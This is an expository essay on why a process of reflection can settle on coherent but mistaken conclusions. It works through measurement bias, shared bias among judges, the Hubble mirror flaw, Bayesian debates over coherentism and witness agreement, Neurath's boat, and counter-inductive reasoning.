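# Coherent but mistaken outcomes that a process of reflection cannot detect from within

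## Which errors can a process of reflection notice, and which can it not?

A reflection process is any procedure that starts from judgments, revises them by some rule, and ends in or moves towards an outcome. Examples include a person who thinks about a moral question for a month, a society that argues about punishment for a century, and a committee that scores applications, discusses the scores and votes. The starting point consists of the initial judgments, any prior probabilities that come with them, and the standards for revising both. The revision rule turns those standards into changes, such as dropping a belief, lowering a probability or asking another judge.

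A process of reflection can catch some of its mistakes without outside help. Someone who believes that every promise binds, and also that nobody need keep a promise to a murderer, can notice the contradiction by reasoning alone. Other mistakes, called coherent errors, leave the whole set of conclusions consistent, so there is no contradiction to notice. Philosophers have raised this difficulty for coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard worry, the "isolation objection", that a good fit among beliefs is an internal matter and may have nothing to do with the world outside them.

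The question matters for the long reflection, an idea that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a period in which humanity, no longer at risk of catastrophe, debates what a good life is and what kind of society would best support it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints interviews in which MacAskill suggests spending ten thousand years, or even a million, on this reflection before humanity settles the stars and takes its moral errors along. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai fears that the process could drift to a wrong destination, or that overconfident people would end it early. Neither failure would necessarily produce a contradiction.

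### Signs of error that appear from within

Contradiction is the most familiar sign of error. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false, whatever the subject, but the contradiction alone does not show which.

Reflection can notice instability on repetition in much the same way. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book on human judgment, that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their two estimates differed by 71% on average. Because the task had not changed, at least one of any two differing estimates from the same developer was wrong, and anyone can know that without waiting to see how long the work took.

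Judges can also disagree. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, discusses two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which sent the same submissions to two separately staffed committees. In each experiment, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). This disagreement shows that something other than quality decided many cases, even if nobody knows which papers were good.

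A failed prediction is a different sort of evidence because it depends on an event outside the process of reflection. If rain was forecast and the day stayed dry, the forecast was wrong, and no amount of rereading it would have revealed that. Events regularly test predictions about weather, sales and bridges, but they may never test an answer to the question of what is ultimately of value. A process that deals with such questions therefore has to rely on contradiction, instability and disagreement to detect its errors, and it matters a good deal which errors those can reveal.

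### Bias, noise and the missing bull's-eye

A process of reflection notices some kinds of error more easily than others. Kahneman and colleagues use a shooting range to explain why. One team's shots land in a tight cluster to one side of the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent gunsight. Another team's shots scatter all over the target, roughly centred on the middle. The first team has a bias, or systematic error, which pushes results the same way each time. The second team has noise, which varies from shot to shot and averages out. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, similarly defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements.

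Now turn the target round, so that only the holes show. The scatter is as easy to measure as before. But a tight cluster in the wrong place and a tight cluster on the bull's-eye look the same. What has gone missing is the ground truth, the right answers against which someone could score the judgments. A line of algebra shows the asymmetry. Write x for the individual judgments, m for their mean and t for the truth:

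average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise. The noise term does not contain the truth t, so we could estimate the scatter very precisely from a million more shots and still know nothing more about the bias.

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be poorly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it rains on about seven in ten of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Testing this requires a record of the weather, because 70% for rain and 30% for no rain add up to 100% whether it rains on seven in ten of those days or four in ten.

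More judges might seem to be the remedy, and they are if their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake gives no hint of what the next judge's will be. Shared errors, the same mistake in several judges, behave quite differently. Arbuzov puts the contrast in a formula. Suppose each of k judges has a lasting personal slant, the slants have variance σ², and any two judges' slants correlate at ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). The slant that survives in the panel's average then has variance

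σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

When ρ is zero, the bracket is 1/k and a large enough panel removes the problem, but when ρ is positive, the bracket never falls below ρ, however many judges join. Twelve judges whose similar training gives them a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's verdicts therefore become much steadier but hardly more accurate on points where the judges share a bias. Any bias that every judge everywhere holds is not in the formula, and averaging leaves it unchanged.

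Disagreement among judges reveals mistakes they make separately, but not a mistake they all share. If they all make the same mistake, they agree, just as they would if they were all right.

### What a check can miss

A check misses an error exactly when the error leaves the check's result unchanged. If x is the outputs a process would have given without the error, e(x) is the outputs it did give, and C is the check, then the error escapes when C(e(x)) = C(x). People also have to know beforehand what result C should give, as they do when it tests whether two numbers are equal. Many errors would shift the average of all the outputs too, but people can't use that shift to detect an error if they don't know what the average should be.

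A carpenter can check a ruler by measuring two boards separately, then laying them end to end and measuring the pair. The two separate readings should add up to the combined one, and the carpenter knows this without knowing any of the true lengths. Suppose the ruler has stretched by 2%, so that each printed centimetre is really 1.02 cm long. Or suppose instead that its first centimetre has worn away, which adds 1 cm to every reading.

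| Fault | True lengths (cm) | Readings (cm) | Do the parts sum to the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler stretched by 2% | 30.6, 20.4 and 51 | 30, 20 and 50 | Yes: 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Worn end adds 1 cm | 30, 20 and 50 | 31, 21 and 51 | No: 31 + 21 = 52 |

Both faults are systematic, so repeating the measurements with either ruler gives the same wrong numbers and reveals neither fault. Comparing the sum of the two short measurements with the long one reveals the worn end, because the sum includes the extra centimetre twice and the long measurement includes it only once. The mismatch equals the error: for true lengths a and b and an added error c, it is (a + c) + (b + c) − (a + b + c) = c. The carpenter can then correct every reading by subtracting 1 cm, without needing a better ruler.

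The stretch divides all three readings by the same number, which preserves sums. A right-angled frame with true sides of 30.6, 40.8 and 51 cm measures 30, 40 and 50, and those readings also satisfy Pythagoras' theorem. More geometrical checks of this kind would not reveal the stretch, because they give the same result at any scale. A second ruler from the same factory would not help either if the factory stretches them all, because it would share the error and agree with the first.

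A check that involves something besides rulers would help. A pendulum that measures 100 cm on the stretched ruler is really 102 cm long, so it swings about 1% more slowly than a true 100 cm pendulum. A clock and a known value for gravity would reveal the difference. They are an external anchor, meaning information whose reliability does not depend on the judgments under test.

Bias can sometimes be corrected without an external reference. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys methods engineers use to measure accurately without an externally calibrated object. One is reversal, as when someone checks a spirit level by turning it end for end. Any fault in the level then tilts the reading the other way, and half the difference between the two readings is the error. Arbuzov mentions a counterpart in the use of language models to choose between two answers. Some models favour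 an answer because of its place in the order, and showing the pair in both orders cancels that preference. It does not cancel a preference for the longer answer, which is the same answer in either order. Reversal works when someone can find an operation that changes the error's effect without changing the correct result.

The same insensitivity can also make an error harmless. A stretched ruler still picks out the longer of two boards, just as, in Arbuzov's model, a bias that raises every candidate's score equally cannot change who wins. Someone who measures both an alcove and its shelf with the stretched ruler will get a shelf that fits. But if they measure a 51 cm window as 50 cm and order the glass from a shop with an accurate ruler, the glass will be too small. Coherent errors can last a long time in a process that checks its results only against each other, and they do damage when those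 results are combined with something that doesn't share the errors.

### Detecting, looking and correcting

Calling an error "undetectable" can conflate three questions: whether any check open to the process could detect it, whether the people running the process have reason to look for it, and whether they could correct it once they had found it. The answers can differ for the same error, as the well-documented case of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror shows.

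NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the mirror's faulty shape to one test instrument. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, polished the glass to match an optical template produced by a device called a reflective null corrector. A lens in that device sat 1.3 mm out of place, which made the template wrong. The finished mirror matched the template better than the contract required but missed its specified shape by ten times the tolerance. Further comparison with the template could not have revealed the error, because a mirror polished to a wrong template can match it as closely as a correct mirror would match a correct template.

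Yet two other instruments in the same programme did detect the error. Perkin-Elmer discounted both readings. Its engineers believed that only the reflective null corrector was precise enough, and they attributed the discrepancies to faults in the cruder devices. They confused the precision needed to certify a mirror with the precision needed to notice a gross mistake. NASA's investigators later found that one of the discounted instruments was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the other to 0.14, while the error in the mirror was about 0.4. Some technical staff were deeply worried at the time, but there is no sign that anyone formally reported their concerns outside their division. An advisory group suggested simple tests for gross error, but the suggestion was not taken seriously in a project that was short of money and behind schedule. The people in charge saw no acceptable reason to investigate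 further, and the mirror's excellent match with the template gave them a reason not to.

Investigators found the null corrector as the polishers had left it, measured the misplaced lens, and could explain the blur in detail. In December 1993, astronauts installed optics that compensated for the flawed mirror, according to NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw*.

Detecting an error and being able to correct it do not always go together. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations have evidence of noise in their judgments but do not want to look at it, partly because it makes people look bad and partly because they do not know how to intervene. When two rulers from different factories disagree by 2%, the disagreement reveals an error but not which ruler is wrong. The stretched ruler on its own has an error that no calculation from its readings can expose, but a carpenter who somehow learns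 about the 2% can correct every old reading in the notebook by multiplying it by 1.02. Glass already cut to the old readings will still be the wrong size, and a civilisation that discovers its mistake after settling the stars may likewise be unable to undo the results.

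## Does agreement among beliefs show that they are true?

Most beliefs rest on other beliefs. Someone thinks tomorrow is Wednesday because they think today is Tuesday, and they think today is Tuesday because that is the date on the newspaper. The supporting beliefs must be justified too, so the chain of reasons must go on forever, stop at a belief that needs no support from others, or return to where it began. Foundationalists say it stops. Coherentists reject the idea of a chain. They hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by fitting into such a system.

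According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentism is a minority view among theorists of knowledge. It has more support in moral philosophy, where many follow John Rawls and adjust their judgments and principles until they reach reflective equilibrium. Coherentism is a view about justification, not truth. Most modern coherentists think that a belief is true if it matches the world, so they need to explain why beliefs that fit together are likely to be true.

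Coherence in this sense is more than consistency. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday do not conflict, but they do nothing for each other either. The beliefs that Moe is wincing, squealing and yelling "that hurts" hang together, because Moe's being in pain would explain all three. Laurence BonJour, whose book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is the best-known modern defence of coherentism, gave five criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

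1. A coherent system is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more "probabilistically consistent" it is. Believing something while also believing it to be extremely improbable counts against it.
3. Inferential connections between beliefs add to coherence, and more so the more numerous and the stronger they are.
4. A split into parts with few connections between them reduces coherence.
5. Unexplained anomalies reduce it too.

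BonJour says little about how to weigh his criteria for coherence against each other when one system has stronger inferential connections and another has fewer unexplained anomalies. Even the first criterion, logical consistency, is harder to apply than it looks. Alvin Plantinga points out in *BonJourian Coherentism*, from the Gifford Lectures, that philosophical claims are typically either true in every possible world or false in every one. A false claim of that kind is impossible, so making such beliefs consistent in the broadest sense is as hard as making them true. In practice, people can only rule out contradictions obvious enough for them to notice.

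### The bishop on the gallows

The isolation objection arises because all five criteria concern relations among beliefs. The related alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, there are equally coherent systems that contradict it. A novelist could rewrite a detective's file so that every clue against the butler pointed to the gardener, and the new file would be as coherent as the old one. If coherence were enough for justification, the conclusions of both files would be justified.

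Bertrand Russell gave the standard example of the objection in 1910, in an attack on the Oxford philosopher H. H. Joachim, who held that truth itself consists in coherence. William Stubbs, a Bishop of Oxford, died in his bed in 1901. Russell argued that "Bishop Stubbs died on the gallows" could still fit into a coherent story about his life, and would then be true under Joachim's theory.

A common reply, which appears in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that nobody believes the story about the bishop and the gallows and that someone just made it up. A rule that let people believe whatever they made up would soon lead them into contradictions, since they could just as easily make up that the bishop drowned at sea or died from eating too many bananas. A coherentist may therefore require a system of beliefs to contain serious controls on which beliefs can enter it.

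The reply works against Russell's example only because that story is known to be invented. Suppose a town's only chronicler confused Stubbs with somebody else, and the town now believes Stubbs was hanged. Its schoolbooks, sermons and street names all repeat the mistake. The townspeople have not made anything up, and they really do hold these beliefs. Whether the controls would reveal the mistake depends on what the controls are.

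### A system that keeps taking in observations

BonJour used observation as a check on coherence. Someone who looks up from a book may find themselves believing that there is a dog in the room, without having inferred it or chosen to believe it. BonJour called such beliefs "cognitively spontaneous". Under his Observation Requirement, a justified system must treat a reasonable variety of them as likely to be true, so its owner can't simply dismiss them.

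BonJour then argued from the system's survival, as Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*. A coherent system is fragile, since one observation that can't be explained away can overturn much of its theory. If the system stays coherent for years as new observations arrive, without constant repair, BonJour thought the best explanation is that the things people seem to observe cause their beliefs about them, and that the system is roughly true overall. The longer the system stays coherent in this way, the stronger the argument. New observations could also correct the misinformed town's mistake, for example if someone there finds an obituary from 1901.

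This is a good argument against many errors. The carpenter's ruler with the worn end, for example, would soon cause trouble for anyone who kept using it. But the bias could be in the observations themselves and affect all of them alike. BonJour considered this case and said that the skewed picture could stay stable only if there were an isomorphism between it and the true one, meaning a one-to-one match that preserves the relations between things. He thought that this would be a massive coincidence.

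Beliefs can agree with one another without being true. If a factory fault leaves a ruler uniformly stretched, its readings are false but keep the same proportions as the true lengths, so they agree with one another. A single fault causes all the errors, so this agreement is not a coincidence. A carpenter could take spontaneous readings from the ruler for a lifetime, and the resulting beliefs would stay coherent even though they were false.

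BonJour could answer that lengths are only a small part of anyone's beliefs. Checking the ruler against a pendulum and a clock would reveal its error, and the more kinds of observation there are, the fewer distortions can fit them all. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust a picture of the world built from many unrelated instruments, but it helps little when every observation comes through the same channel. Hauptli also cites Marshall Swain's objection that a distorted picture can last, as the belief systems of religiously committed people and the skewed beliefs of ordinary non-scientists already show.

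Bayes' theorem makes the difficulty plain. Compare the hypothesis that the system is roughly true with a rival hypothesis on which it is systematically wrong:

P(true | stays coherent) / P(rival | stays coherent) = [P(stays coherent | true) / P(stays coherent | rival)] × [P(true) / P(rival)]

If the rival would keep the system coherent just as reliably, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the long record of coherence leaves the odds unchanged. BonJour accepted this for sceptical hypotheses, such as Descartes' demon who feeds people orderly illusions, but argued that they were less probable to begin with. He said that a demon could have produced any experience, whereas evolution can explain how creatures with accurate senses came to exist. William Alston replied that one could easily add a story about why the demon prefers orderly illusions, and that the evidence for evolution comes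 from the very observations in question. An ordinary shared bias is harder to dismiss than a demon, because there is no general reason to think it improbable.

BonJour eventually gave up his coherentism. Susan Haack had argued in *Coherentism Discomposed* that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous between a reading that does not guarantee any real input from experience and one that does but makes the theory no longer coherentist. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), BonJour conceded that the alternative-systems objection "recurs all over again", because an invented system can contain the claim that it receives observations. His earlier answer, much like the reply to Russell, was that a system must actually be believed and applied. But knowing which system one believes requires direct awareness of one's own beliefs, and a pure coherentist cannot appeal to that.

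### Two witnesses

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave coherentists their favourite example, in which several rather unreliable witnesses who have not conferred tell the same story. A false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so they would be unlikely to all tell the same one unless it were true. Lewis added that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed, and claimed that if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would establish the story even if no single report had any credibility of its own.

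Probability theory can settle a good part of this. Let A be the claim that the witnesses make, with a prior probability of 0.1, and let E1 and E2 be their reports that A is true. Suppose that each witness reports A with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one report,

P(A | E1) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

and after two independent reports,

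P(A | E1, E2) = (0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.064 / 0.1 = 0.64

Here "independent" means conditionally independent, so given whether A is true, one witness's report does not change the probability of the other's. If the second witness merely copies the first, the second report would follow whether or not A was true, so it adds no evidence. If each witness reports A with probability 0.3 whether A is true or false, no number of reports changes the probability that A is true.

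| Witnesses | P(A) after one report | P(A) after two agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, reporting A with probability 0.8 if true and 0.2 if false | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| The same, but the second copies the first | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Independent, reporting A with probability 0.3 either way | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In all three rows the reports agree perfectly, so their content is no guide to which row one is in.

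The last row is an instance of a general result, which Michael Huemer first argued for in 1997 and Erik Olsson proved more generally in 2002. Suppose that neither report has any value alone, so that P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A). By Bayes' theorem, each report is then exactly as likely if A is false as if A is true. Conditional independence lets us multiply the two probabilities, and the product is also the same whether A is true or false. Therefore P(A | E1, E2) = P(A). But if each report has some value and they are conditionally independent, the two together always support A more than either does alone. Agreement can increase credibility that the reports already have, as Lewis thought, but under these conditions it can't give credibility to reports that have none.

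Agreement can also be evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, describes a model of Olsson's in which two witnesses are either both perfectly reliable or both guessing at random. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and a 0.2 chance that the witnesses are reliable. When one witness names Forbes, the chance that they are reliable doesn't change, because a reliable witness and a guesser each had a 0.1 chance of naming him. When the second witness also names Forbes, the chance that they are reliable rises to 0.71 and the chance that Forbes is guilty rises to 0.74. This evidence is internal, since no one needs to know who committed the crime to obtain it.

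But that model includes only two possibilities, reliability and guesswork. A third is that both witnesses are repeating one rumour, whose suspect was chosen at random. Suppose reliability and rumour each have a probability of 0.2, and guesswork 0.6. When both witnesses name Forbes, guesswork falls to 0.13, while reliability and rumour both rise to 0.43. Agreement among more witnesses of the same kind would make guesswork negligible but leave reliability and rumour equally likely, so the probability that Forbes is guilty would never rise above 0.55. The beliefs of one mind, or of people who grew up with the same teachers, are in this respect more like witnesses who may have heard the same rumour than like strangers who have never met.

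### Can agreement rescue worthless reports?

Olsson's proof is valid, so the dispute is about whether its conditions capture what BonJour meant. Roche argues in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that they do not. On Roche's reading, BonJour thinks that a report E1 has no credibility if its content A is as likely to be false as true (P(A | E1) = 0.5). Olsson's condition is that the report does not change the probability of A. These conditions are very different when there are ten equally likely suspects. Suppose that each witness is as likely to be a habitual truth-teller as a habitual liar, and that liars choose at random among the false answers. A truth-teller always names the culprit, but a liar names any particular innocent suspect only one time in nine. A single report that Smith did it therefore raises the probability that he did from 0.1 to 0.5, and two independent reports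 raise it to 0.9.

BonJour said that agreement could convince us even when each report is more likely to be false than true, and on this reading he was right. If liars outnumber truth-tellers by four to one, a single report raises the probability that it was Smith to only 0.2, but five independent reports raise it to about 0.87. Liars would have to be nine times as common as truth-tellers for a report to be worthless in Olsson's sense. Roche thinks it is unreasonable to demand that coherence work under such conditions. He suggests that the fair test is whether it works for someone who has no idea how reliable their beliefs are.

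Olsson answers that such a person has already given each report some credibility, which BonJour said he could do without. Roche replies that coherentists deny only that a belief can be *justified* without the support of other beliefs, and that they can accept that some beliefs are correlated with the truth. This may well save coherentism as a theory of justification. It changes less for detecting errors, because the calculation still requires both the correlation and the independence, and neither follows from the agreement of the reports.

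In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 paper, Huemer explains why he came to think his own earlier refutation was mistaken. He says a coherentist needs only a weaker condition than conditional independence, namely that once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. He also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not back it up, or P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A). Under these conditions, agreement can raise the probability of A. Without the redefinition, the weaker condition would absurdly imply that two witnesses who both fail to assert A provide evidence for it.

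Yet under the new definition, the first report is already evidence for A on its own, so it was never worthless in Olsson's sense. Before anyone has heard from the second witness, P(A | E1) is an average over two cases, one in which the second witness agrees and one in which they don't. Under Huemer's conditions, the probability of A is higher than P(A) in the first case and equal to P(A) in the second, so the average is higher than P(A). Conal Duddy found another way around the proof, showing in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2013) that it does not apply when the testimonies also agree on incidental details.

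Poston accepts the theorem but disputes the lesson drawn from it. He argues that the theorem constrains only one set of probabilities at one time. Noticing that several observations fit together can lead a person to adopt a new set, in which each observation counts as evidence even though it did not before. His example begins one night when he saw an odd shadow in his small son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the boy, who was about two, said something like "snake", and they went on playing. A few days after that his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake", which was a normal thing to say in their games. None of these events alone had made him suspect a snake, but together they did, and he found one after taking all the furniture out of the room.

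Poston draws a comparison with a coin that someone takes for granted is fair. If it lands heads 723 times in 1,000, any sensible person will start to suspect it. But someone who began certain that it was fair, and who updates only by Bayes' rule, can never come to doubt it. Poston also builds a formal model that includes the extra proposition "the evidence is coherent". In this model, isolated reports are worthless as evidence, but coherent reports confirm the hypothesis. He grants that the conditions of worthlessness and independence do not guarantee this result, since other probabilities satisfy both conditions and make coherent reports count *against* the hypothesis.

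The story is a convincing account of how people come to take evidence seriously, but it gives no reason why noticing agreement should lead someone towards "there is a snake" rather than "the children have been reading the same picture book". Poston distinguished between the two by searching the room, which provided a new observation rather than another check of how well the reports fitted together.

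### Is the more coherent story the more probable one?

Coherence might still be useful for comparisons: if two sets of reports come from equally good sources, the more coherent set might be more likely to be true. Testing this requires a measure of coherence, and philosophers have proposed many. One is the overlap between two claims, P(A and B) / P(A or B). Another, due to Tomoji Shogenji, is P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)], which is higher when the agreement is more striking. All of these measures depend only on the probabilities of the reports' contents, not on their sources.

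A measure of coherence is truth-conducive if, whenever it ranks one set of reported claims above another, the first set is more likely to be true given the reports, other things being equal. The comparison assumes that the reports are conditionally independent, that each has some credibility, and that the sources behind the two sets are equally reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure is truth-conducive even under these favourable conditions, although Olsson's proof does not rule out measures that are uninformative in his test case.

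Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that every claim in the set is true. Their proof uses pairs of three-claim sets that change places as reliability varies, and it is easy to construct one. In the first set, either all three claims are true (probability 0.1) or exactly one is (0.9). In the second, all three are true with probability 0.1, exactly two with probability 0.2, and none with probability 0.7. Let x be the chance that a source affirms a false claim divided by the chance that it affirms a true one. Once all three reports are in, the probabilities that everything reported is true are

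First set: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9x²)

Second set: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2x + 0.7x³)

The first set is more probable when the sources are good (x = 0.1), at 0.92 against 0.83, but the second is more probable when they are poor (x = 0.5), at 0.35 against 0.31. A coherence measure has to rank the sets without using x, so whichever set it ranks higher, the other will be more probable at some level of reliability. Ranking them as equally coherent also fails, because under the definition used here they would then have to be equally probable.

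Olsson needs only two witnesses who both say the same thing. He fixes the initial probability that they are reliable and varies the prior probability of what they say. Take the earlier model, with two witnesses who are either perfectly reliable or guessing, and compare a case with ten suspects to a case with two:

| Chance that the witnesses are reliable | Probability that Forbes is guilty, ten suspects | Probability that Forbes is guilty, two suspects |
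|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Shogenji's measure gives the ten-suspect agreement a coherence of 10 and the two-suspect agreement a coherence of 2. This order is right in the top row but wrong in the bottom row, and it is wrong whenever the chance that the witnesses are reliable is below 1 in 9. A measure that scored the two-suspect agreement higher would be wrong in the top row. The overlap measure avoids both errors by giving both cases a score of 1, but it then gives no information about which to believe. Olsson proved that no measure is both informative in such cases and truth-conducive.

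Both theorems depend on what "other things being equal" means. Huemer argues that the prior probability of each separate claim should be equal, as well as that of the whole set. In the three-claim example the separate priors differ (0.4 in the first set and about 0.23 in the second). If they matched, the reversal could not happen, because the difference between the two denominators would be a constant times x(1 − x)², which never changes sign as x goes from 0 to 1. Schupbach has also found plausible conditions under which coherence is truth-conducive. But holding more and more things equal risks making the connection with truth hold by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on content. Two witnesses who each assert A are coherent in a way that one witness who says it twice is not, although the content is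 the same. This seems fair, but it means that anyone judging coherence needs to know where the reports came from.

The theorems show that a more coherent set of beliefs is not guaranteed to be more probable, but it may still tend to be. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, nearly all the established measures of coherence gave the higher score to the more probable set in most cases, though some did so more often than others. Incoherence also remains a warning sign. In the town that believes its bishop was hanged, agreement between the schoolbooks and the sermons is weak evidence that he was, but if an old parish register records that he died in bed, at least one of these sources is wrong.

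## Can inquiry correct itself with no secure starting point?

People whose beliefs are coherent but false may still reach the truth, as long as they keep finding and repairing the faults. Otto Neurath, a social scientist in the interwar Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, thought that all inquiry works this way. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared scientists to sailors "who must rebuild their ship on the open sea" and can never take it apart in dry dock. He had already used the image in *Anti-Spengler* (1921), where he wrote that sailors who remove a beam must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship supports them. With old timber and driftwood they can eventually renew the whole ship, but only a little at a time.

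In 1932 Neurath argued against his colleague Rudolf Carnap, who had suggested that protocol sentences need no verification and so could serve as a foundation for science. A protocol sentence is an observation report, for example that Otto perceived a table in the room at 3:15. Neurath replied that scientists may discard any sentence, including a protocol sentence. He imagined a scholar named Kalon who writes with both hands at once, the left reporting that Kalon saw only a table in the room and the right that he saw only a bird. Scientists can't keep both reports, though it may be impossible to tell which one to drop, or whether to drop both.

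Neurath also described a sorting machine whose gears consist of accepted laws and reports. People throw new reports into it, and a bell rings if one of them causes a contradiction. They must then replace the report or rebuild the machine. The bell does not ring for an error that is consistent with the accepted laws and the other reports. If Kalon had written "bird" with both hands while looking at a table, and nobody else had been in the room, the machine would have accepted both reports.

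The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the ship famous by placing Neurath's lines at the front of *Word and Object* (1960). He used it to argue that philosophers, like scientists, work within science and have no place outside it from which to judge it. Wilfrid Sellars made a similar point in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He wrote that science is rational because it corrects itself, not because it has a foundation, and that it can put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once".

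The image of sailors repairing their ship at sea is a good answer to anyone who thinks that repair requires at least one belief that can't be wrong. The sailors can replace any plank, though not all of them at once, so they don't need a dry dock. But they do need enough sound planks to stand on while they work, and they need to be able to detect leaks. On a real ship they can, because water comes in through a hole even if the crew believes the hull is sound.

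The sailors' standard for judging planks is harder to repair. Suppose they test timber by tapping it, and believe that a dull thud means sound wood when it means rot. They will carefully throw good planks overboard and fit rotten ones until every plank on the ship passes inspection. The sea would eventually reveal the mistake, perhaps too late. In an inquiry with no such external test, people could remain satisfied with a mistaken result indefinitely.

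### Checking a source of belief by using it

William Alston, who criticised BonJour's argument about the demon, called a closely related problem "epistemic circularity". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains his argument that nobody can show that perception, memory, introspection or reasoning is reliable without at some point using premises that come from that same source.

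*Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* sets out the simplest defence of perception, which appeals to its track record. My senses indicated many different things about my surroundings, and those things were true. My senses were therefore accurate on those occasions, and by induction they are accurate in general. The conclusion is not among the premises, so the argument is not circular in the ordinary way. But my only way of knowing that those things were true was to look, listen or touch. Someone could give a crystal ball a perfect score by the same method, checking its past pronouncements by consulting the ball again.

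Alston nevertheless described his results in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) as mostly optimistic. He thought that a person can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that sight is reliable. If sight is reliable, the track-record argument can then give them a justified belief that it is. That may be right, but the crystal gazer can say the same about the ball, and the two cases differ only in whether the source is in fact reliable. Alston also tried to show that trusting our usual sources is practically rational, without assuming that they are reliable. Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that this attempt to evaluate them from outside fails.

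Still, some circular checks provide more evidence than others. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so sight and touch sometimes disagree. A long record of agreement between them is therefore some evidence that both are reliable. A crystal gazer who checks the ball's earlier answers by consulting it again gets much less evidence, because a ball that simply repeats itself will pass however wrong those answers were.

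### A reasoner who learns backwards

Induction means expecting the future to resemble the past. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any argument from experience in favour of induction would be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. A counter-inductive reasoner would think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again.

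In his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses such reasoners, beginning with an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If every draw has the same unknown probability of being red, and all values of that probability were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour and nobody puts any back, the chance is 7/11, because seven red balls and four white ones remain. Both calculations give red a 1/2 chance before any draws, but the same nine draws lower that chance in the first case and raise it in the second.

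The reasoner could apply the urn's lesson to sunrises by imagining a barrel with a limited number of slips marked "yes", one of which disappears each time the Sun rises. The first sunrise after the slips ran out would refute this belief. Another version, based on Laplace's rule of succession, can never be refuted this way. The rule, which gave 4/11 for the urn, puts the probability of another sunrise after r sunrises in n days at (r + 1)/(n + 2). A counter-inductive reasoner can instead use the number of days *without* a sunrise, which gives (n − r + 1)/(n + 2).

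| Sunrises so far, with none missed | Probability of another, Laplace's rule | Probability of another, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| 100 | 101/102 | 1/102 |

Both rules are probabilistically coherent. After any history, each gives sunrise and darkness probabilities that add up to 1, which is enough to fix a consistent probability for every possible sequence of days. Some cruder reversals are incoherent. If an urn held three colours and someone set the probability of each colour to one minus its observed frequency, the probabilities would add up to 2.

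A user of the reversed rule predicts darkness every morning and is wrong every morning. After a hundred sunrises, the rule gives a 101/102 chance that the Sun will stay down tomorrow, so its user gives the rule the same chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky imagines asking such beings why they keep using priors that never work, and they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" This is an extreme case of a more general result, that a coherent forecaster always expects its own forecasts to be well calibrated.

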